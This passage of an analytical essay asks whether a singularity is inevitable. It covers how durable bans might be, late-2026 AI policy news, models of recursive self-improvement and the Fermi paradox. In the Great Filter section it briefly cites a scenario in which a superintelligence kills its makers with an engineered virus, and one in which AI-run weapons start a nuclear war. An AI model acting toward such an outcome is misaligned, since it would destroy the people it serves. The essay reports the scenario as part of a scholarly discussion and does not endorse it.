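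Restraint failed globally as soon as one country succeeded. The global outcome is the more relevant comparison, because one superintelligence may be enough for a singularity. If 31 countries each had an independent 70% chance of giving up their programmes, the chance that all of them would do so would be 0.7³¹, or about 1 in 63,000. Even a high rate of restraint among individual countries would therefore do almost nothing to prevent a technology that only needs to be built once.

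Maas suggests that restraint may be more common than it appears. Dangerous weapons are famous, while abandoned plans end up as footnotes, so historians probably miss many cases. That is plausible, but there is also a bias in the other direction. People give up most ideas because they are too expensive or don't work, and these cases are easily mistaken for restraint. One of Maas's examples is Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, but an air force could destroy more with many smaller bombs, so giving it up required little restraint.

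### Why a delay is not a refusal

One of Maas's cases involves AI. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Computers kept improving and other people took up the goal again, so the refusal did not last.

A delay can still be worthwhile. It may give researchers time to make a technology safe, and most people alive today care a good deal about the next 50 years. But a ban can prevent a species from ever reaching a singularity only if it lasts as long as the species keeps its technology.

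Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. The chance that it is still in force after 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After 1,000 years it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Even a ban that looks secure in any one year is almost certain to fail eventually.

Now suppose that the yearly chance starts at 1% but halves every decade, because inspections improve or the ban becomes a habit. The yearly chances then add up to a finite total, however long the ban lasts:

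10 × 1% + 10 × 0.5% + 10 × 0.25% + … = 20%

For small risks, the chance of avoiding all of them is approximately e raised to minus their total. Here the total is 0.2, so the ban has a probability of e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of lasting for ever. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, the ban would have about an 82% chance of lasting 20 years and a lower chance of lasting longer.

As with Bostrom's cycles of collapse and recovery, the risk has to keep falling, and fast enough.

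| Yearly chance of breakdown | Still standing after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1 in 101 the first year, 1 in 102 the second, and so on | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade for 50 years, then constant | 81% | 61% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade without end | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the third row, the ban still fails eventually, even though the annual risk ends up at only about 0.03%.

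The historical cases are too short to show which row applies to real institutions. A ban with a constant 1% yearly risk of collapse has a 61% chance of surviving its first 50 years, so a treaty from the 1970s would probably still be in force today even if it were on course to collapse. Japan's restraint lasted much longer and then ended for a reason its government could do little about.

Restraint can become easier with time. AI Impacts points out that technologies normally get cheaper as people build more of them. When countries stopped building reactors, engineers stopped learning how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive and became less tempting. The geoengineering taboo worked in a similar way. Reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth might be worth trillions of dollars a year by mid-century, but opponents have blocked experiments because nobody has shown that it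 is safe, which nobody can do without experiments.

For AI, the same mechanism would probably be weaker. A ban on superintelligence would not stop people from making better chips for films, weather forecasts and permitted AI. To use invented figures, if a superintelligence cost $10 billion to train and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $10 million after ten years. The possible builders would grow from a handful of companies to many thousands, and inspectors would have to improve quickly to keep the yearly risk from rising. A lasting refusal would probably require limits on computing hardware or published research, which would affect many people with no interest in superintelligence.

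### Who could build one now

Superintelligence has few possible builders in late 2026. *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and only two countries in the race. Moving the frontier slightly forward costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and the researchers who can do it are so few that they keep moving between the same firms. Borretti asks how something so centralised could be inevitable, and adds that it would have been much easier to call nuclear proliferation inevitable when countries as different as Indonesia and Switzerland wanted the bomb.

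Two companies is an undercount, since *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists four leading American laboratories, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. But even with four American companies and a few Chinese ones, the American and Chinese governments could still stop the work if they both wanted to. This is a strong argument against the claim that superintelligence will arrive within ten years whatever people do, but a weaker one about the next thousand years, because the small number of companies depends on the present cost of training.

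Some developers also give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, releases its Kimi models this way. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, no government can take it back, just as governments could not take back encryption software in the 1990s.

Although anyone can download Kimi, however, very few organisations could have trained it, and using a model costs far less than producing a better one. Open weights make it very hard to withdraw existing abilities, but they do not put the next advance within everybody's reach. That would change if a downloaded model could improve itself on a modest number of chips.

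A country thinking of stopping alone has more to fear from rivals that train their own models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Even a lead of several years would allow only a long pause, which might be very useful for testing models, rather than a permanent stop.

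Maas lists features that helped people give up other technologies: a long path to an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He thinks these are weak or missing in AI. The first is certainly missing, as companies earn billions from each generation of models. Public aversion is stronger than it was when he wrote in 2022. AI Impacts adds that a reactor under construction is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI can look just like one updating a search engine.

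### Bans and talks in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to pace the development of their best models. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all publicly agreed within nine hours. Such agreement among competitors was remarkable, but they endorsed only a slower pace. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's ladder of possible agreements with rival governments. It starts with a ban on AI that helps to make biological weapons, continues with shared testing, and has at the top a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would still allow machines to design their successors, but more slowly.

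Six days after the agreement, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, claiming that a joint slowdown breaks competition law. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but in July senior employees had described intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，"AI减速"又成空话* (2026), a Chinese article whose title calls the slowdown empty talk, reported signs that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were still testing their next models.

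Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations and would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it covers much of what most people call AGI. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. It has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

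In November Casar called for a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republicans, but drafting one will be hard. The September bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw products already in use. Supporters might reply that a ban has to apply before the dangerous stage, but the objection shows how hard it is to draw a line across a series of small improvements. Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* identified the same problem, since almost any project to improve AI might bring AGI closer, and stopping all of them seems extremely unlikely.

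The American government opposes a ban. After Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for safeguards, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). President Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). That makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Borretti disagrees, arguing that China can see as well as anyone that a machine nobody controls would be a disaster for its builder too, so both countries have a reason to hold back.

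The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements. The American one calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but only because Trump prefers that name for AI in general. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). But the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

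The most specific commitment concerns weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Both could keep the promise and still build a superintelligence. The talks could lead to inspections, without which no ban is likely to last, but so far neither country has offered to give anything up.

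### What human restraint would show about other species

If humans permanently refused to build a superintelligence, they would prove that a technological species can do so. That would be strong evidence against the idea that nearly every such species reaches a singularity. Building one would be weaker evidence for it.

Suppose someone thinks the fraction of capable species that refuse for good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They would then see a 10% chance that at most one species in ten refuses, which is roughly what the general-pattern view requires. Learning that humans had refused would reduce that chance to 1% (0.1²), while learning that humans had gone ahead would raise it only to 19% (1 − 0.9²).

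The calculation treats humans as a random sample of technological species, but they may be unusual. Most of the restraint in the table depended on human institutions or feelings, such as medical ethics and distaste for cloning, which another species might not share. It would be just as hard to generalise from human failure. If the United States and China race each other to a superintelligence, we could infer little from that about a planet with one government. A better precedent for such a planet might be Japan under the shoguns, except that the planet would face no foreign warships.

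Physical obstacles are more likely to be the same elsewhere. Enriching uranium is difficult on any planet, so a species trying to limit nuclear weapons would have the same advantage that humans had. Whether it could limit superintelligence as easily depends on the minimum computing power a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows yet.

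## Does AI that improves AI speed up or level off?

A civilisation might race to build a superintelligence, put its best machines to work on it, and still find that each improvement took more effort than the last one had saved. Progress would then slow down whatever anyone decided, so no ban would be needed and no competitor would reach superintelligence.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough defence of this view. Thorstad, a philosopher, is willing to assume that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improving machines will then quickly become several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. That would require intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate over many generations of machines, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs far stronger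 evidence than its defenders have offered.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry's research effort grew about eighteen-fold. He argues that handing the research to machines would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from the researcher.

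Progress can also depend on a step that nobody can speed up. If machines did nine tenths of a job instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the job would go only ten times faster. In AI, the slow steps might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Physics limits the hardware too. Thorstad notes that transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that pushing more energy through a circuit can overheat it.

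His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things engineers improve. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

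The chess result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially growing odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since published one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It rated software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task AI could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Neither scale measures intelligence, but an intelligence explosion depends on a narrower quantity, how much a better machine speeds up the search for the next one.

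Chalmers assumed that greater intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whom he considered only slightly better at design than an average person, although Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right to me, but they show only that Chalmers has not proved his assumption.

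### Futures in which the software never works

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge's (2007) notes for a talk, describes one way progress could level off. In this scenario, the "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to make good use of faster hardware. Larger and larger software projects fail, some so badly that their sponsors have to abandon them. Customers stop paying for faster chips they cannot exploit, so manufacturers stop developing them, and hardware stagnates with no physical barrier in sight. The singularity still has not happened by 2040.

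Vinge sketched three futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", countries go back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), threatening each other with nuclear arsenals, and one day use them. In "The Golden Age", the population is stable at about three billion, and education and long lives bring thousands of good years. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found this last future the most plausible of the three, but he still considered a singularity the most likely outcome unless there was a catastrophe.

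The Age of Failed Dreams is a feedback loop in which bad software weakens demand for hardware, and hardware stagnates. Since the revival of deep learning, the loop has run the other way. Neural networks can use as much hardware as anyone will supply, and the money they attract pays for more. The failure Vinge described could still happen later if AI stopped improving and investors gave up on it. Even that might only be a long delay, since Vinge thought it reasonable to expect that the species would become "something greater" within 20,000 or 50,000 years in any case.

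### A model of the feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a simple economic model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to ask whether the loop would speed up. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Capability here means how much useful work the software gets out of those computers, so doubling it is like doubling the number of researchers. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

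If C is capability and E is total effort, then in suitable units C = E^r, which means that E = C^(1/r). Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the researchers are now twice as productive, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
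|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 510 years |

When r is above 1, progress speeds up. With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years, so something outside the model would have to slow it before then. When r is below 1, progress slows down but never stops. With r at 0.8, the software still becomes a thousand times more capable in 12 years, so a species could get very far even while its progress was slowing.

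Thorstad's example of computer chips leads to a different conclusion in this model. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r is roughly 5. Although chip research became far less productive, progress would have accelerated enormously if chips had done the research themselves and a chip with twice the transistors had been twice as good at it.

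The same figures weaken one of Thorstad's criticisms of Bostrom. Bostrom treated a system's speed of progress as the design effort applied to it divided by its resistance to improvement. He assumed that resistance falls as intelligence rises, on the grounds that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but it grew eighteen-fold while capacity grew about two-million-fold, so correcting for it makes little difference. His case against Bostrom therefore depends mostly on his other point, that a chip with twice the transistors is not twice as intelligent.

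### A reply to Thorstad

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes much to critics such as Thorstad and calls the most extreme scenarios of runaway improvement highly improbable. But it defends as credible the idea that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI models' capabilities by enough to matter for safety.

Thorstad's own argument is compatible with this. He says that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He disputes growth through many orders of magnitude, over which even a small decline in productivity compounds into a large one. Vinge's definition does not require so much growth. If machines became clearly better than the best human researchers and took over the work of progress, that would be a singularity even if they improved only slowly afterwards. Levelling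 off would rule out a singularity only if it began before machines reached that point or very soon after.

The reply does not show that they will reach it. A model can become much more useful or dangerous while people still do the most important research. So the reply and most of Thorstad's argument could both be correct without settling whether a singularity in Vinge's sense will happen.

### Estimates of r

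Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1, because AI software had improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown. Much of the underlying work came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate how research effort turns into new ideas and applies them to cases ranging from whole economies to software.

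Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* begins with computer chess, one of the few fields with frequent measurements of software progress. It estimates r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which implies a slowdown. But Stockfish plays only one game, so it may run out of possible improvements sooner than AI in general.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. The central estimates were all above 1, and highest for language models, but very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly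 tripled. With computing weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

Both methods measure effort badly. The transformer design behind most language models uses a technique inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. OpenAI also benefits from academic research that does not appear in its budget. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has grown more slowly than the companies', so including it would probably raise r. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

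Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and that much of the rest may come from a few changes that help more as models get larger. If so, an AI that was very good at inventing algorithms but had no new data or computers might improve much more slowly than the past trend implies. The same article says that some earlier analyses relied on overly conservative estimates, which is a reason to expect faster improvement.

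A more basic weakness is that the model counts researchers but barely accounts for their ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. If a more intelligent researcher can find ideas that no number of weaker ones would, the feedback could be much stronger than r indicates. It could also be weaker, since intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

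### Computers, experiments and the division of work

The simple model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. They test ideas by training AI models, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If the number of computers stayed the same, a million AI researchers would have to share them.

Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of research spending goes to computing. On one standard economic assumption, doubling the researchers without adding computers would then raise research effort by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Each doubling of capability would take 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, that factor is 1.41 instead of 0.89, so ten doublings would take about 37 years instead of three. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3, and Ho and Whitfill say this adjustment puts all their estimates below the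 threshold.

Another common assumption is that computing and labour are complements, so that an abundance of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. That limit would rule out infinite growth, but progress would hardly have levelled off, since what now takes a year would take about 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find.

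*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure which assumption is right. In its model, an explosion requires both that researchers can substitute for computing power easily enough and that AI improves itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. Its baseline estimate, from data on leading laboratories, is that substitution is easy, but a second version that accounts for the increased size of frontier experiments suggests that it is hard. Because a reasonable change to the model reverses the conclusion, the data settle very little. Ho and Whitfill suggest a more direct test, in which researchers would receive randomly chosen computing budgets and each group's discoveries would be compared.

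Even with plenty of computers, research may be hard to divide. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one idea. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Trammell argues that models of technological progress have left out people's ability to divide, coordinate and recombine research. AI systems might be better at this than people, since they can share information quickly, or worse, since copies of one model may all have the same ideas. Trammell says the constraint could delay a singularity, but does not claim it would prevent one.

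The months it takes to train a large model impose a similar limit. Forethought calls the time needed for each round of AI improving AI a neglected factor. Infinite growth requires that time to shrink towards zero, so a minimum training time would rule out infinite growth but still allow very rapid change.

### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

AI now does much of the routine work in AI laboratories. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The company distinguishes three kinds of work: carrying out a specified task (such as fixing a broken button), finding a way to reach a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. Its most senior employees do the third kind, and an AI that designed its own successor would have to do it too.

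*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes the situation in March with an analogy much like Thorstad's pond. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but cannot reach the rest. The robot pushes the frontier forward at first, and then the returns diminish sharply. This is true of any one robot, but whether progress levels off depends on whether the apples it picks help to build a taller robot, and how much taller.

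In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

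The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI systems were helping scientists design, train and debug new ones. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

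The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to keep improving its models at the same rate, as the chip industry needed eighteen times the research effort to maintain its pace. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress was not accelerating. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

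A real speed-up could also be too small to detect. In an invented example, coding takes up 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it five times faster. The same work then takes 68% as long, so the researchers get about 1.5 times as much done. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, total effort rises by only about 14%. A speed-up of that size would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the pace of progress.

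People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. METR's 2025 experiment with 16 experienced open-source programmers found that AI tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between belief and result is a good reason to give controlled measurements more weight than interviews. A July 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found signs that AI was increasing contributions to the codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is evidence that AI helps with one part of the work, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole is progressing faster.

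Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch calculated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, beating the earlier trend and the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

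Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. That is a real advance, but Epoch AI had earlier listed GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, so scores can change by a few points. A 14% acceleration would add only about two points a year. The scores also do not show whether a jump above the trend came from AI's contribution to research, more computing power or a chance good idea.

Progress has not levelled off, since the newest models are above a trend that was already steep. AI does a growing share of the work, but this has not produced an obvious explosion. People still choose the problems and steer most of the work, while the feedback model describes what happens when they no longer do. Today's measurements are therefore weak evidence about whether r is above the threshold. Better evidence would be a series of generations in which the gains kept getting larger, or arriving sooner,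 while computing power grew no faster than before.

### Which of these limits apply on other planets

Some of the obstacles would exist for any species. Energy and matter are finite everywhere, signals cannot travel faster than light, and a process cannot finish before its slowest necessary step. Sensible researchers also tend to make the easier discoveries first, and making the same discovery twice is worth no more than making it once.

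Physical limits alone are unlikely to keep machines from reaching their makers' level of intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that matter can support human intelligence without much energy, and any technological species will have similar proof in its own brains. Building a machine that intelligent may be very hard, but it cannot be physically impossible.

Other obstacles come from how people now build AI. Computing takes two-thirds of research spending because of what chips and engineers cost in the 2020s. The need for huge training runs and human-written text comes from one method, deep learning. A species that built AI by copying the structure of its own brains, or found a way for AI to learn from far less data, could spend much less on computing and have a different r. Its AI might also have less room to improve if the first designs were already close to the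 best possible.

How quickly improvements in learning become harder to find may partly be a mathematical fact, the same for every species. If so, uncertainty about r differs from uncertainty about politics, which could vary from one species to another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the returns are high enough for runaway improvement. If the returns are the same everywhere, either nearly all species with human-level machines would achieve it or nearly none would, and the 50% is the probability that nearly all would, not the share of species that would. A clear result on Earth would then, unlike most facts about human history, be evidence about every other planet where a species gets that far.

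## What the absence of visible alien civilisations implies

If nearly every technology-creating species reaches a singularity, some should have reached one long before humans existed. *Permanence*, an essay by the astronomer Ćirković, cites an estimate that the average Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. A superintelligence that rebuilt its planetary system or spread from star to star should be conspicuous, even though nobody could observe its thinking from a distance.

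In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch, "Where is everybody?" The Fermi paradox is the conflict between expecting many alien civilisations and seeing no sign of them. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) credits David Viewing with first spelling out the paradox in 1975. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a civilisation capable of interstellar travel could spread across the Galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The Galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so there has been plenty of time for this to happen.

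Astronomers have looked for radio signals, laser pulses and the waste heat of Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would surround a star to collect its energy. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) reviews the candidates, and nobody has confirmed any of them. The "Wow" radio signal has never recurred. One recent search listed 54 possible Dyson spheres and a second listed seven, but another astronomer has questioned them.

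### Kurzweil's conclusion that humans are first

Kurzweil used to think there must be many advanced civilisations, but he changed his mind because of the law of accelerating returns. He calculates that a civilisation with radio needs two centuries at most to reach Type II, when it uses all the energy of its star. Its machine intelligence then fills the matter around it and can keep evolving only by spreading outwards, soon at almost the speed of light. If millions of civilisations had arisen over billions of years, many would be far ahead of ours and impossible to miss. Since nobody has seen one, he concludes that there probably are none and that "we are in the lead".

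Kurzweil therefore keeps the general pattern and gives up the belief that other civilisations exist. His conclusion follows if all technological species expand as he describes. But the absence of visible civilisations conflicts only with believing both that civilisations are common and that they expand, so someone more confident that they are common could conclude instead that they do not expand.

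He admits that humans seem extremely unlikely to be the first civilisation among so many planets. He answers with the anthropic principle, which says that observers can only find themselves where observers exist. This explains why members of the first civilisation would find themselves in it, but it gives no reason to think humans are the first rather than one of many quiet species.

Kurzweil also considers whether other civilisations might be hiding, but finds it odd that millions of them would all choose to. He allows that their light may not have reached Earth yet. His own theory makes this a serious possibility, because a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after it became visible. If it started a million light-years away and expanded at 99% of the speed of light, its first light would reach Earth after a million years and its machines about 10,000 years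 later. For nearly all of that time, observers on Earth would see no sign of it.

Finding a civilisation that had used computers for thousands of years and stayed at home would be strong evidence against Kurzweil's view. A single radio signal might be enough, if astronomers could tell that the civilisation that sent it was that old.

### AI as a filter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that there is a "Great Filter", one or more very unlikely steps between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through the Galaxy. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) suggests that AI may be this filter. AI improves much faster than spaceflight, so a civilisation would face the dangers of AI while it still lived on one planet, with no settlements elsewhere to survive a disaster. Garrett estimates that technological civilisations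 typically last 100 to 200 years.

Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war, which prevents a singularity. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, so the singularity has already happened. The second kind explains why we see no alien civilisations only if the machine also perishes or never leaves its home planet, but Garrett himself writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to exploring space.

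*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a similar objection. It is hard to explain why a civilisation with advanced AI and industry that runs itself would not send out at least a few probes or archives. The paper rejects the idea that rational machines would all stay at home, since what is rational depends on one's goals, and preserving life or knowledge would be a good reason to spread. But it predicts that the expansion would be quiet, so an empty-looking sky would not show that the Galaxy was empty.

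The filter would also have to be extremely reliable. On Garrett's optimistic assumptions, a new technological civilisation appears in the Galaxy about once a century, which amounts to ten million in the past billion years. If only one in a million had survived its AI and spread, ten would have done so. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the same point about self-destruction in general, arguing that the paradox would be hardly any weaker if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves.

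A signal from a civilisation that had lived with AI for thousands of years would count against Garrett's filter. So would an alien machine in the Solar System, even if its makers were long dead.

*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which expects civilisations to die out through falling birth rates, argues that machines will probably never become conscious, because if they could, we would see them colonising the universe. This does not follow, because a machine could build copies of itself and send them to other stars without being conscious. Vinge's definition of the singularity also requires greater intelligence, not consciousness.

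### Civilisations that disappear from view

A year after proposing the filter, Garrett published a nearly opposite explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived but recognisable only briefly. Below some level of technology, Kₘᵢₙ, their signals are too weak to detect from another star. Above a higher level, Kₘₐₓ, they use methods that human instruments cannot pick up. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, the time between the two levels is

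τ = ln(Kₘₐₓ/Kₘᵢₙ) / α

Garrett guesses that technology improves about a millionfold between the two levels, which takes 20 doublings. If technology doubles every century, the civilisation is detectable for about 2,000 years. If it doubles every five years, that period falls to about a century, and if self-improving machines double it every year, the period falls to 20 years.

Garrett makes almost the same calculation in two papers, multiplying 0.01 new civilisations a year by 100 to 200 years to conclude that astronomers could expect to find one or two in the Galaxy. The 100 to 200 years are a civilisation's lifespan in the 2024 paper and the time it remains recognisable in the 2025 paper. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore consistent with many having died out or with many having become superintelligences that astronomers would not recognise.

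Human radio gives the second explanation some support. Within about 50 years, a few powerful broadcasting masts gave way to billions of weak, directional transmitters. But new methods of communication would not hide the heat that any machine gives off when it uses energy, and Garrett recommends looking for waste heat from very large structures. Finding such a structure around an old civilisation would count against the idea that advanced technology disappears from view. An old civilisation that still used radio would be weaker evidence, because Garrett expects searches to find mainly civilisations that develop slowly.

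John Smart, who believes that civilisations develop through fixed stages, proposes in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that every sufficiently advanced civilisation turns inward. It moves its computing into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms, and ends in something like a black hole, which may be an ideal place to compute and to merge with other civilisations. In Smart's theory, a singularity is a general pattern, and we don't detect advanced civilisations because they have turned inward.

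Astronomers might be able to check two predictions of Smart's hypothesis. The first is that a civilisation's radio leakage, and later the visible signs of its planet, should "reliably cease" as it goes through its singularity. The second is that planets with signs of life should be unusually rare in an inner ring of the Galaxy, because the oldest civilisations should lie there. Finding a normal number of such planets in the ring would count against the hypothesis, but a shortage would support it only modestly, since exploding stars are more common towards the centre of the Galaxy and might have sterilised planets there.

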